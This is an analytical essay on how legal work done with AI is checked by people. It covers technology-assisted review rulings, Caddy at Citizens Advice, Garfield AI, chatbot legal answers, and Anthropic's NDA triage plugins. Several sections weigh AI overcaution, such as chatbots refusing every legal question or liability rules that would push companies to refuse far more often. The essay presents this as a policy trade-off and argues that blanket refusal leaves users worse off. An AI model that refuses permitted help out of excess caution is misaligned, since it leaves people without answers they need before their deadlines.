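In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck in New York wrote the first judicial opinion to approve technology-assisted review. He made his approval depend on quality-control testing, and he thought a court was unlikely to decide when review could stop until the parties had trained the software and verified its results. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), the same court required the parties to design their review and its quality control in proportion to the case. A later order set out a validation protocol for both sides. In England, the High Court approved the method in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), where the parties had agreed to use it.

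American courts have since asked parties to measure their searches more often than to reach a particular score. In litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a federal court in California required disclosure of recall in 2024 but set no minimum, according to Ahmadia and colleagues. In 2025 it let Uber check samples of decisions by the plaintiffs' lawyers about which of their clients' social media was relevant (JD Supra, *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*), thereby testing the lawyers' judgement as well as the search.

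Language models appeared in court filings soon afterwards. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) reports that the parties agreed on a proposed protocol naming generative AI for relevance review. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) still found no authority declaring such use reasonable. In July 2026, a federal magistrate judge decided *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn had filtered its documents with 25 keyword searches and used Relativity's language-model tool, aiR, for the final relevance decisions. People checked samples from each category of the tool's decisions. The plaintiffs did not challenge the use of aiR itself (DLA Piper, 2026). They asked for elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers, and the judge refused. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains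 that she wanted evidence of a specific deficiency, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents.

That is difficult for the plaintiffs, because much of the evidence for a deficiency would be in the discarded documents, which only LinkedIn can sample. The ruling limits what a party must disclose but does not excuse it from sampling. Parties can also agree to do more than the ruling requires. According to the podcaster Twigger, the parties in *James v. Cerebro Systems* accepted a protocol with its own validation calculations and disclosure of the prompts, though she says she would never have agreed to it.

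### Language models as first reviewers

To use a language model, lawyers write a prompt describing what makes a document relevant, and the model applies that description to each document separately. The lawyers test the prompt on documents that people have labelled without seeing the model's answers, then revise it until the model's answers match those labels well enough.

Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* (2026) describes scores from 0 to 4, with 2 for borderline documents. The tool produces a rationale for each prediction and a counterargument listing facts or assumptions that could reverse it. It normally quotes the document only when it scores it as borderline or relevant. Relativity recommends manual review if the tool repeatedly flags a quotation as possibly unsupported. Documents that the tool cannot process receive −1. A second attempt may fix some errors, but a document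 with no extracted text, or too much, will fail every time. A legal team needs a rule that sends every document still scored −1 to a person, because otherwise those documents can go unread for reasons unrelated to relevance.

For borderline documents, Relativity suggests a separate cutoff for each issue: 3 where the issue is clear-cut and 2 where it is more nuanced. Someone still has to resolve the documents graded 2 if the team wants a firm decision. The e-discovery company HaystackID found in one project that doing this by hand would be expensive, and its *Optimizing Document Review* (2025) describes combining aiR with older ranking software to deal with these documents. Relativity also says scores may shift between adjacent levels, for example from 1 to 2, when a team runs the same prompt again, so a document could go unread after one run and reach a lawyer after the next.

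Relativity also advises quality-control teams to focus on borderline documents and those flagged as uncertain "instead of targeted random sampling". This is a sensible way to find doubtful decisions, but it would miss the spreadsheets that the software had confidently rated as irrelevant. A team that follows the advice still needs to randomly sample the documents graded 0 or 1.

Privileged documents, chiefly confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice, need a separate check because a party may withhold them even when they are relevant. Relativity says its tool can flag potentially privileged material for withholding or further review. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) treats human review of such classifications as part of the supervising attorney's responsibility. The relevance cutoff is a poor guide to privilege because missing a privileged document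 can give the other side the client's legal advice, while missing a relevant one leaves the production incomplete. A written rule could send every document to or from a known lawyer for privilege review, whatever its score, and require a check on a sample of the unflagged documents before production.

### Two reviews of the same documents

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of aiR with an ordinary managed review on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. The managed review used Relativity's older active-learning software and a team of 24 people. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard of federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and found 73 relevant. Robert Keeling, who led the study,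 reports these figures on Relativity's website in *Results Are In*:

| | aiR | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The comparison favours aiR less than the table suggests. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, obtained the data and point out that the team could reject documents the older software had selected, while nobody filtered aiR's selections. If the same team has the final say in both reviews, recall is 59.5% for aiR and 64% for the older software. If nobody filters either, recall is 88% for aiR and 97.2% for the older software, which had selected 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. The 88% figure counts aiR's borderline and failed documents as selected. Cormack and Grossman have promoted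 continuous active learning for years, so they have their own interest in the outcome. They report that a version of it, trained on 2,000 of the team's labels, performed about as well as aiR. All of these results come from one heavily publicised case.

Their percentages also show that the managed review missed 26 of the 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample. The older software left out two, and the review team read and rejected the other 24.

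The team's own validation missed this almost entirely. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the team sampled the documents it had set aside, which is the standard check, and estimated that it had found 100% of the relevant material. That check covered the software's decisions but not the reviewers' mistaken rejections, which also went back into the software as training examples. Cameron concludes that validation has to cover people and software together.

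The expert's labels were fallible too. Of the documents that either he or the team called relevant, they agreed on only 32%. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which this overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 16% to 35%. The "64% recall" therefore partly measures how often the team agreed with one expert. After his blind review, the Redgrave researchers showed him aiR's reasons for selecting 151 documents that he had rejected. He changed ten to relevant and, according to Cameron, six to borderline. Keeling presents the ten as material the tool helped the expert find. Cameron objects that no second expert judged whether the reasons were correct or merely persuasive, and that nobody tested whether the tool's reasons could lead him to reverse a correct decision. This is a good objection, and it favours having lawyers record their own decision before they see the model's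 reasons.

### Sampling the items nobody escalated

An office has to sample the items that nobody escalated, and the Redgrave result suggests sampling the items that lawyers have already cleared as well. The person reading the sample should not know the score or the earlier decision.

E-Discovery Bulletin (2016) sets out an opposing view, that elusion and control sets are not essential to continuous active learning. With that method, lawyers see relevant documents become scarcer as they work down the ranking, which helps them decide when further reading is not worth the cost. This depends on reviewers recognising relevant documents, which they often failed to do in the Redgrave review.

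Sampling need not take much time. In the invented example, a lawyer reads 2,400 of 800,000 discarded documents, or 0.3%. But the number of relevant documents in the sample limits the estimate's precision. Redgrave's sample of 1,000 documents contained 73 relevant ones, and the 95% interval for the team's recall still ran from 52% to 75%. Ahmadia and colleagues advise deciding before the review what result would lead to more work, so that a team close to its deadline doesn't choose the standard after seeing the estimate.

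Document review also allows time to correct mistakes, because the team can sample the discarded documents before it hands anything over. The purchasing manager, by contrast, signs her agreement as soon as the system clears it. Each month, her legal department could hold back a random 20 of the 800 agreements that clear the threshold and mix them into the lawyer's queue without their scores. If the lawyer found no errors in the 240 agreements sampled over a year, the department could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1.25%, provided that the vendor had not changed the model that year.

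## Caddy and Garfield AI: human checking in services for the public

Citizens Advice is a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales that gives free help with benefits, debt and housing. When its advisers started using an AI assistant called Caddy, a supervisor read every draft before an adviser could use it, whereas document reviewers sample a collection and leave most of it unread. Garfield AI, a law firm that recovers small debts through software, opened with extra oversight that it could later relax. Both organisations have to decide when their staff can safely read less, and many of the people who use such services have no other lawyer to ask.

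### From the adviser's question to the client

Trainees at Citizens Advice have traditionally messaged a supervisor when they get stuck on a case. *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, Stanford Law School's account of a March 2025 talk by Stuart Pearson of the charity's Greater Manchester group, reports that clients waited because there were too few experienced supervisors for the number of questions. Pearson's group built Caddy with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team, to write the first draft of the supervisor's answer.

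Suppose a client phones to ask whether she can keep a benefit if she starts a college course. The adviser types the question into the office's chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK, the government's website, and Citizens Advice's own reference material, and a language model drafts an answer with links to the pages it used. The draft goes first to a supervisor, who can approve or reject it and add edits or comments. If she approves it, the adviser receives the answer with any context she added. If she rejects it, the adviser sees only her comments, according to i.AI's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. The adviser then explains the answer to the client, who never deals with Caddy.

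The process escalates every draft without using a confidence score, so coverage is zero. A rejection also helps the adviser more than an abstention would, because she gets a comment from someone who knows the subject while the client is still waiting.

However, the supervisor reads Caddy's draft before forming her own view, often with other questions waiting, which makes automation bias more likely. She can check the draft quickly if she opens the links.

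### What the Caddy trial measured

i.AI and Citizens Advice tested Caddy in a randomised trial. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports results from more than 1,000 calls, with a control group of advisers who did not have the tool. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices. Supervisors passed on 80% of the drafts without revision, and an approved answer usually reached the adviser in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

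Reports of the time saved differ. Stanford Law School reports a fall from ten minutes to four, which it describes as 50%, though it is 60%. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a repost of a Sky News report, uses a different measure, average call length, and reports a fall from eight minutes to four. Neither figure isolates the supervisor's time. If supervisors are the bottleneck, the important figure is how many minutes they spend on each question, with and without a draft.

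The 80% is an approval rate, although Stanford Law School treats it as the share of correct answers. Two offices that each process 1,000 drafts could both report 80% with different error rates. In the first, 200 drafts are wrong and the supervisors catch them all. In the second, 300 are wrong and the supervisors catch 200, so 100 of the 800 approved answers, or one in eight, are wrong. If the second office's supervisors had caught only 100 errors, its approval rate would have risen to 90%. A rising approval rate is therefore weak evidence that supervisors can stop checking.

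To tell the two offices apart, someone would have to research a sample of the same questions without seeing Caddy's drafts and then compare the answers. i.AI has done something close to this for Consult, its tool for sorting responses to public consultations. In a Scottish Government consultation with over 2,000 responses, expert reviewers also reviewed every response by hand as a benchmark. *Insights*, i.AI's list of publications up to June 2026, includes several evaluations of Consult but only a blog post on Caddy. The trial summaries also don't show what happened to the clients, since "resolved" was the adviser's own judgement during or after the call.

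Pearson's team looked into the other 20%. Some drafts failed because two websites did not cover specialised welfare and debt questions, and others because the adviser's question was vague. More sources would help with the first problem. For the second, the team planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions, which may reduce the number of drafts supervisors reject because facts are missing.

Caddy has since spread well beyond the trial. According to i.AI's *Building better frontline services*, archived in September 2026, more than 40 Citizens Advice offices use it, over 70 are waiting, and i.AI hopes to reach all 250. The page also gives a 90% approval rating from advisers. This measures how much advisers like the tool, so it doesn't show an improvement on the supervisors' 80%.

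The same page describes Caddy as sending responses for human checks "when needed". The government's earlier summary, *Caddy*, said that advisers and supervisors always reviewed them. The new wording may be loose, or it may reflect a change that Pearson discussed in 2025, when some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves and the team was considering letting experienced staff do so. If offices have made that change, it matters who decides that a check is needed, and on what grounds.

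### What Garfield may do, and who answers for it

Garfield handles a narrower kind of work. The SRA authorised it in May 2025 as the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. Anyone in England can give most kinds of legal advice, but conducting litigation for someone else requires authorisation, so Garfield needed a regulator's approval, while a chatbot that explains debt law would not need it.

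Garfield AI's clients are mainly small businesses with unpaid invoices of up to £10,000. A client uploads the invoice and contract, and the system generates the documents, handles correspondence and guides the client through the small claims process as far as trial. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access* lists the opening prices: £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before action, and £50 for a claim form with particulars of claim.

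The SRA's conditions bar the system from proposing case law, which guards against invented citations like those in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. They also require the client to approve each step before the system takes it. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

The client's approval is a good check on facts, such as whether the customer has paid, but a poor check on law. A freelancer may not know that she has named the wrong legal entity as defendant or claimed interest at the wrong rate. Either mistake could still occur under a ban on case law, so the solicitor has to catch such errors.

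It is less clear how much the solicitors read. According to the SRA's statement, there will be "greater oversight of claims in the initial launch phase", which implies less oversight later. The statement does not specify whether a solicitor reads every document during that phase, when the phase ends or how large any later sample must be. It establishes who is accountable, but not whether Garfield has moved from checking every document to checking a sample.

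The prices give a firm reason to check only a sample. If a solicitor's time costs £150 an hour (an invented figure), three minutes of reading costs as much as the firm charges for a letter before action, and 48 seconds costs as much as it charges for a reminder. The £50 charge for a claim form would cover 20 minutes. Spending one minute on one in every twenty reminders would cost about 13p per reminder, averaged over all reminders.

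Volume alone does not yet seem to require checking only a sample of Garfield AI's outputs. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that clients had started more than 600 claims on the platform in a little over a year. That is two or three each working day, few enough for a solicitor to read every claim form. Since claim forms go to a court and reminders do not, it would be sensible to keep reading every claim form and check a sample of the reminders.

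Garfield's first reported court victory, in June 2026, also involved a human barrister. A freelancer won £7,000 from a hospitality business at Wandsworth County Court after using Garfield to prepare the claim and respond to a counterclaim. The firm instructed the barrister, Dominic Li, shortly before the trial, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026). The win shows that the documents were good enough for one claim to succeed with a barrister in court, but it doesn't establish an error rate for the other 600 claims.

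### Evidence for moving from every output to a sample

Checking every answer is expensive, but it gives an office the evidence it needs before it can safely check fewer. Each correction documents an error if the supervisor records what was wrong and how much harm it could have done. An office learns much less if it keeps only a thumbs up or thumbs down. Any office also needs to know how many errors its supervisors miss, which it can estimate by having a second person answer some of the same questions from scratch and comparing the results with the approved answers.

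*i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) suggests a non-inferiority test as the standard to meet. The test, borrowed from medicine, checks whether a new method is worse than the existing one by no more than a margin chosen beforehand. For Caddy, the existing method is a supervisor answering without a draft. Suppose those answers are wrong 4% of the time and Citizens Advice will accept at most one percentage point more. If Caddy's unreviewed drafts are also wrong 4% of the time, a trial needs about 4,700 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that they meet this standard at the usual 5% level. With a margin of two points, it needs about 1,200. The published Caddy trial, with a little over 1,000 calls, was too small to test the one-point margin even if someone had checked the answers independently.

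An average across all questions would also hide poor results on the ones that matter most. Caddy might be excellent on council tax discounts and poor on eviction notices, and the easy questions could still get it past the 4% test. So an office should relax checking one subject at a time, starting where errors are easy to put right. Some subjects should stay with a supervisor whatever the test result. Immigration is the clearest British example, because the law restricts who may give immigration advice. Pearson explained in SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), a set of answers published by Scotland's voluntary-sector council, that Caddy complied because a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validated each response. That argument does not hold without the supervisor's check.

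Pearson's team also planned a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review, and that might eventually feed a chatbot for clients. This is more cautious than releasing new drafts unread, since a person has already approved the text. But an approved answer is correct only for the facts in the original question and the law on that day. A client who is 17 may get an answer vetted for someone who is 18, or benefit rules may have changed since the answer was approved. The bank would need a date on each answer, a rule that withdraws an answer when its source page changes, and a check that the new question really matches the old one. The model could get that match wrong, so someone should sample the matches as well as the answers.

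A new version of the model requires new evidence, as with the ABA's contract test. i.AI says that its tools change constantly and that evaluators might test a "frozen snapshot". An office should return to closer checking until it has results for the new version, and whenever the sample contains more errors than the margin allows.

### When nobody is available to receive the question

Everything so far assumes that a supervisor or solicitor is available to take escalated questions. Outside organisations like these, there may be nobody to take them, in which case deferral amounts to abstention.

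AdviceUK is a membership body for independent advice services in the UK. Its report *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) includes a poll that AdviceUK commissioned. Among people who had sought free, independent advice, 31% had been unable to get it, were still waiting, or had waited over a month for at least one problem. In a separate survey, 51% of the member organisations that responded had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity. AdviceUK's *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (2026) adds that experienced advisers are leaving for better-paid work. AdviceUK is campaigning for more funding, but these findings are consistent with the queue that led Citizens Advice to build Caddy.

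In the same poll, 35% of UK adults had already asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for help with problems such as money, benefits, housing or the law. 81% agreed that AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems, but people who prefer a human adviser cannot always get one.

The earlier cost rule compared an unreviewed answer with a lawyer's review. Without a lawyer, the comparison is with no answer. Let *p* again be the probability that the answer is wrong, *B* the benefit of a right answer over no answer, and *H* the harm of a wrong answer over no answer. Answering is better when (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, which gives

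*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose a tenant receives an eviction notice. If a right answer would benefit her by 2,000 and a wrong one would harm her by 6,000 (both figures are invented), the system should answer as long as its chance of error is below 25%. The manufacturer's limit was 0.75% because its staff could ask a lawyer on site. If the system gives the tenant a narrower answer, with only the deadline for responding and where to find the official form, the benefit and harm might both fall to 1,500, which would raise the limit to 50%.

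This is the best argument for answering with limits, and GOV.UK Chat shows one way to set them. The UK government's assistant answers questions by restating published guidance and linking to the original pages. It "does not attempt to provide advice", according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). A routing step first sorts questions by what the user wants. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says one purpose of this step is to give people a constructive way forward when the assistant cannot meet their request, for example because they have asked for advice. The tenant could learn how much notice the rules require, but she would still have to work out whether her landlord's letter satisfies them, which is probably what she wanted to know.

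A chatbot from a Centre for Homelessness Impact project assesses a person's housing situation, gives tailored advice from sources such as Shelter and Citizens Advice, and drafts letters to landlords or the council. In October 2025, the centre announced a randomised trial to test whether the tool reduces the number of people to whom councils owe a homelessness duty. This is a much more meaningful measure than an approval rate because it reflects harm from both bad answers and a lack of answers.

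The argument for refusing starts from the user's inability to spot a mistake. Caddy's supervisor can open the links and recognise a rule that does not fit, whereas the tenant may act on a wrong date and lose her home. She has no solicitor to hold responsible and no insurance to claim on. After reading a fluent answer, she may also stop looking for an adviser, who would have asked about the unpaid benefit behind her rent arrears. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* reports that the financial advice consumers get from language models lacks nuance. The harm is real, since people without lawyers account for more of the American cases in Charlotin's database than lawyers do.

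These are good reasons to refuse some questions, but a service that refuses every question can leave its users worse off than one that answers in part. A third of adults already use chatbots, so many users who are refused will turn to a chatbot with no approved sources or routing step, rather than find an adviser or do nothing.

### Company policies and the unauthorised practice of law

The two AI companies whose models many of these services use have restored a role for professionals, at least in their written policies. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, including legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. ChatGPT continued to answer legal questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, said at the time that the model's behaviour had not changed and that it would still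 help people understand legal information.

Anthropic's usage policy, as updated in September 2025, treats legal guidance to consumers as a high-risk use. It requires an organisation that builds such a service to have a qualified professional review the output before it reaches the consumer, and to disclose that it uses AI. In 2025 Caddy ran on Anthropic's Claude. If it still does, the supervisor's review fits this policy well, and a bank of vetted answers arguably would too. A version that sent clients newly written answers without review would not. A tenant who types her own question directly into Claude has no reviewer under the policy, because she isn't using another organisation's service.

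American law may go further than the companies. Every state restricts the practice of law by people without a licence, and courts have long struggled to separate legal information, which anyone may give, from advice on a particular person's case. In March 2026, the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. It alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer was her opponent and claims a loss because it had to respond to her filings. In the formula above, *H* would have to include the opponent's loss as well as the user's.

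New York's Senate Bill 7263 would let people sue the operator of a chatbot that gives substantive advice reserved for licensed professionals, including lawyers. Operators could not defend themselves by showing that they told users they were talking to a machine. The bill would give a remedy to a tenant who lost her home because a chatbot gave her the wrong date. But because companies would be liable for wrong answers and not for refusals, a cautious company would refuse to answer far more often than is good for tenants. A narrower rule could hold operators liable for tailored advice while protecting answers that restate official guidance and link to it.

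Even when a system is right to refuse to answer, the person still needs help before their deadline. If a tenant has 14 days to respond to a notice and the local advice service has a five-week queue, a referral alone won't get her help in time. The system should ask for the date on the notice, give her the deadline and the form immediately, and send the service a short summary that includes the deadline. An adviser with three free appointments and thirty people waiting can then see who will miss a deadline this week without help.

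## Contract triage by written rules: Anthropic's legal plugins

In-house lawyers can take a company's hard questions, but they may not want to read every routine agreement that the sales team brings in. Anthropic's *NDA Triage Skill* (2026), dated 30 January, gives instructions for sorting confidentiality agreements, also known as non-disclosure agreements or NDAs. It is part of Anthropic's first legal plugin, a package of instructions that a user adds to Claude. Anthropic announced a larger suite, Claude for Legal, in *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), dated 12 May. The suite has 12 plugins for different kinds of legal work. Both products use written rules to sort confidentiality agreements into green, yellow and red, and neither calculates a confidence score.

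### From ten criteria to three colours

The January file has Claude check ten aspects of an agreement, including whether it is mutual, how it defines confidential information, how long it lasts and what happens to copies. Some checks are nearly mechanical. The agreement must contain five standard exceptions, covering information that is public, that the recipient already had, developed independently or received properly from someone else, or that the law requires it to disclose. Other checks need judgement, such as whether the definition is reasonable in scope. The results determine the colour and the route:

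| Colour | What leads to it | Where the agreement goes | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Every condition holds, including all five exceptions and a term of one to three years | To signature, without a lawyer | Same day |
| Yellow | A smaller departure, such as a five-year term or no right to keep backup copies | To a named reviewer, with the issues listed | 1–2 business days |
| Red | A serious term, such as a hidden licence of intellectual property or a fixed penalty for breach | To full legal review; nobody signs | 3–5 business days |

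Suppose a packaging company sends the manufacturer from the earlier example a mutual agreement. It lasts two years, and confidentiality continues for three more. The other terms are standard except clause 9, which bars each company from recruiting the other's employees for 12 months. A ban on recruiting staff is on the red list, and one item from that list is enough to classify the agreement as red. The purchasing manager therefore must not sign it, and the legal department has to negotiate or send back its own form.

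The colour reflects how serious the rule's author considers the term, not how certain Claude is. It isn't an average of the ten checks, since the agreement passes nine of them. A lawyer might need only a minute to strike clause 9.

The May suite would probably rate the same agreement yellow. Anthropic's *NDA Review* makes any obligation beyond confidentiality an automatic yellow, and the sample edit in its yellow report deletes a recruitment ban. The agreement would be red if the manufacturer's playbook listed such bans as never acceptable. The file has no positions of its own because Anthropic considers built-in defaults unsafe when the law, the market and each team's tolerance for risk vary so much. Claude works out whether the company is buying or selling, reads the matching part of the playbook, and may rate an agreement green only if a lawyer has reviewed the positions there.

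That improves on the first plugin. In Anthropic's *triage-nda*, another version of the January file, Claude uses market-standard terms if it finds no playbook, and notes that it has done so. An agreement that meets those terms can go out for signature even though no lawyer at the company has approved them as the test.

### What a green result can hide

Suppose the packaging company's lawyer had written clause 9 as a promise to "respect the continuity of the other party's workforce". Claude might treat this as a courtesy and return green. The manager would see the same green as on an agreement that Claude had read correctly. Clause 7 in the earlier example reached a lawyer because of its low score, but a colour has no score attached. Anthropic's *legal-risk-assessment skill*, a companion file, does rate issues by severity and likelihood, but likelihood there means the chance that a legal risk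 materialises, not the chance that Claude has misread the contract.

Some errors could come from the rules themselves. A residuals clause lets the recipient's staff use whatever they remember of the confidential information. The January rules allow green if such a clause is narrow, but they also list a clause "narrowly scoped to unaided memory" under yellow. The agreement could therefore go to signature the same day or to a lawyer, and the rules include no instruction for choosing. Adding a line that gives priority to the more serious colour would resolve the conflict.

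The January checklist also has no entry for legal costs, which were the problem in clause 7. The nearest check is whether remedies in a mutual agreement apply equally to both sides, which Claude might not connect to legal costs. The May suite has a separate check for legal fees. Neither file includes a check that every schedule is attached.

### How the files handle doubt

The May suite handles doubt about the rules fairly well. If an agreement involves a jurisdiction outside the playbook, Claude flags it. If the playbook does not cover a term, Claude asks the user for a position or marks the agreement yellow. But *NDA Review* has no step for a clause that Claude can't interpret or for text garbled by a bad scan. The first plugin's only instruction on doubt is that counsel should review items the user is uncertain about, which does little for a manager who sees an agreement marked green and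 has no reason to be uncertain.

Asking the user for a position creates another problem, because Claude records the answer in the playbook and applies it to later agreements. Anthropic warns against letting one non-lawyer set the positions that the next non-lawyer relies on, but this step does not check whether the user is a lawyer. A salesperson who answers that residuals clauses are fine could add that position to a section that counsel reviewed months ago. It would be safer to store such answers separately and withhold a green rating until a lawyer has approved them.

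Other parts of the suite mark doubtful statements directly. Anthropic has Claude tag a legal citation "verify" if it comes from the model's own knowledge rather than from a connected research database. The tag depends on the citation's source, so Claude does not have to judge its own confidence, which language models often do badly. Anthropic's *Claude for Law School Clinics* describes a plugin for students who advise clients under a professor's supervision. The plugin marks debatable points and unfamiliar jurisdictions "uncertain", gives a reason, and advises users to "trust the flags more than the absence of flags". The same caution applies to a green agreement, which has no flags.

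### The escalation command

When someone has found a problem in a contract, Anthropic's *escalation-flagger* has Claude work out who should decide it. Claude checks, in order, whether the issue is one that always escalates, such as unlimited liability, whether the contract is worth more than the reviewer may approve, and whether the term is outside every fallback position in the playbook. The first condition that applies determines the approver, and if none applies, the reviewer can decide. In the sample matrix, a paralegal may approve standard terms below $50,000, counsel may approve non-standard terms within the fallbacks below $500,000, and the general counsel decides the rest.

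Claude then drafts a message to the approver, which the lawyer reads and sends. The message quotes the clause and the playbook, gives the options of accepting, pushing back or walking away, and recommends one. Anthropic wants the approver to be able to decide from the message alone. For clause 9, the message is probably enough. But if a liability cap depends on a definition twenty pages earlier, an approver who doesn't open the contract is relying on Claude to have noticed that definition.

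This file also has the clearest rule for uncertain cases. If a term is ambiguous, new or only arguably within a fallback, Claude escalates it and states the question the approver needs to answer. Anthropic argues that a needless escalation takes about 30 seconds of the approver's time, while a missed one leads to signing an unapproved term, which is hard to undo.

Anthropic gives no source for the 30 seconds. If the approver's time costs 150 an hour, 30 seconds costs 1.25. With the earlier figure of 20,000 for an error, the cost rule gives a limit of 1.25 / 20,000, or about 0.006%, so almost any doubt would justify an escalation. However, a 30-second glance catches less than the review that cost 150 in the earlier example, and an approver who receives forty such messages a day will probably start to skim. Anthropic tells Claude not to hold back escalations for this reason and leaves the attorney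 to adjust the thresholds. This division is sensible, but the attorney can't adjust the thresholds well unless someone records how often approvers reject the recommendation.

The command also can't help with a wrongly green agreement, because nobody has found an issue to escalate.

LegalZoom, which sells legal services to small businesses, leaves the decision to escalate to the user. According to Anthropic's page for LegalZoom's plugin, the user gets an AI risk assessment of her contract and can then book a LegalZoom attorney, who receives the full conversation. The attorney has more context than an approver who gets a short message. But the user has to recognise that she needs an attorney, and she needs a LegalZoom attorney plan. A business without a lawyer also has nobody to decide which agreements are safe to sign unread.

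### Steps that stop the work and queues that do not

Anthropic promises in *Commercial Counsel Plugin*, its guide to the plugin that contains *NDA Review*, that Claude will ask for explicit confirmation before anyone files, sends or executes a document. When a non-lawyer gets a green result, Claude asks whether she has reviewed the agreement with an attorney. Unless she explicitly says yes, Claude does not proceed to signature and writes a one-page brief for her to take to an attorney. Anthropic's *Demand Draft* requires a check earlier in the process and bars Claude from drafting a demand letter until the user has considered, among other things, whether the letter could waive privilege or amount to an admission.

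Putting an agreement in a queue or adding a note may not stop it from advancing. If the company has connected its contract-management software, Claude creates no record for a red agreement, so the agreement can't advance there. For a yellow one, Claude offers to create a record with a note listing the flagged items. The agreement then waits for a lawyer only if the company has set up the software to hold it or someone reads the note and acts on it. The suite also runs a weekly check for playbook deviations in recently signed agreements, when it is too late to stop them.

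The clinic plugin lets the professor choose among three levels of review. Under the formal option, documents for clients and courts wait in Anthropic's *supervisor-review-queue* until the professor approves them, edits them or returns them with a note. Under the second, certain documents carry an instruction for the student to check with the professor before sending, but they aren't held for approval. The lightest option relies on standard labels and the clinic's usual meetings. Since a lawyer has to check every authority in a court document, a clinic that files in court would do better with the formal queue.

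Even the firmest of these stops seem to be written instructions. Anthropic's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for contributors, describes most work on the suite as editing prompts and settings rather than application code. Claude can fail to follow an instruction to stop, just as it can misapply a rule about recruitment bans. The manager can also type "yes" without having spoken to anyone. A department that wants a firmer stop could restrict signing rights in its signature software to people it trusts with that decision, which would work whatever Claude does.

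### A lawyer for every output, or only for the hard ones

Anthropic describes every output of the suite as a draft for attorney review, but in the same document it describes the triage as a way to send only the hard agreements to a lawyer. The first plugin has the same tension between its product page, *Legal*, where Anthropic wants licensed attorneys to review all outputs, and the January file, which sends green agreements to signature with "No counsel review required".

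*NDA Review* contains both positions. Only a green agreement can be signed without a lawyer's review, but a non-lawyer who has one must confirm that she has reviewed it with an attorney. If the purchasing manager actually does this, every agreement reaches a lawyer and coverage is zero.

Both statements can hold if the lawyer reviews the rules. Counsel decides what a harmless agreement looks like, writes this into the playbook and delegates matching agreements to the business, much as companies already let managers sign standard forms. This reading fits the requirement that a lawyer review the playbook positions before Claude can issue a green rating. The professional guidance also leaves room for such delegation in low-risk, standardised work, provided someone has tested the tool or checks a sample of its output.

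Counsel has approved the rules but not Claude's application of them. In the example of the reworded clause 9, the playbook was right, but the manager still signed a recruitment ban. Counsel would be unlikely to find out, because she sees only the yellow and red agreements. The suite's playbook monitor probably misses such errors too. It proposes changing a position that lawyers have overridden at least five times in 12 months, and lawyers can override a position only in agreements that reach them. The monitor can therefore show that a rule is too strict, but it will rarely show that Claude marks too many agreements green.

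This is a good objection to delegating the green class without checks. It is weaker against delegation with regular sampling, since a paralegal who sorts agreements can also misapply a good rule. But a department usually has some experience of how often its paralegal makes that mistake.

Anthropic's own lawyers have described a more cautious practice. A December 2025 post from Anthropic presents four of their workflows, all of which leave the final decision to a lawyer. Mark Pike, an associate general counsel, still reads the marketing posts that Claude has checked, but turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours. Anthropic's deployment guide, *Claude for the legal industry*, also has lawyers approve outputs before work proceeds, yet it suggests that a hosted agent might triage thousands of incoming agreements. At that volume, lawyers would more realistically delegate decisions to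 the agent than approve each output. Anthropic has since extended the idea to legal questions from colleagues in *Claude for legal teams*, where routine questions get an immediate answer based on approved guidance and the rest go to a lawyer.

### Testing the green class

Under delegation, the selective risk is the error rate among agreements rated green, and none of these documents reports it. No independent test of the triage's accuracy has been found either. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *nda-review* (2026) rated the May file safe, but that was a security audit. LegalOn, a competitor, reports that in its own benchmark Claude Opus 4.6 took 40.4 seconds to review a contract, while LegalOn's product took 2.3 seconds. The difference hardly matters for an agreement that would otherwise wait a day for a lawyer.

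Anthropic's deployment guide proposes measuring a pilot by the time saved and by how often a lawyer keeps Claude's draft without a meaningful rewrite. Neither measure would reveal a bad agreement wrongly rated green, because signing it on the day it arrives counts as time saved and no lawyer sees it to correct the mistake.

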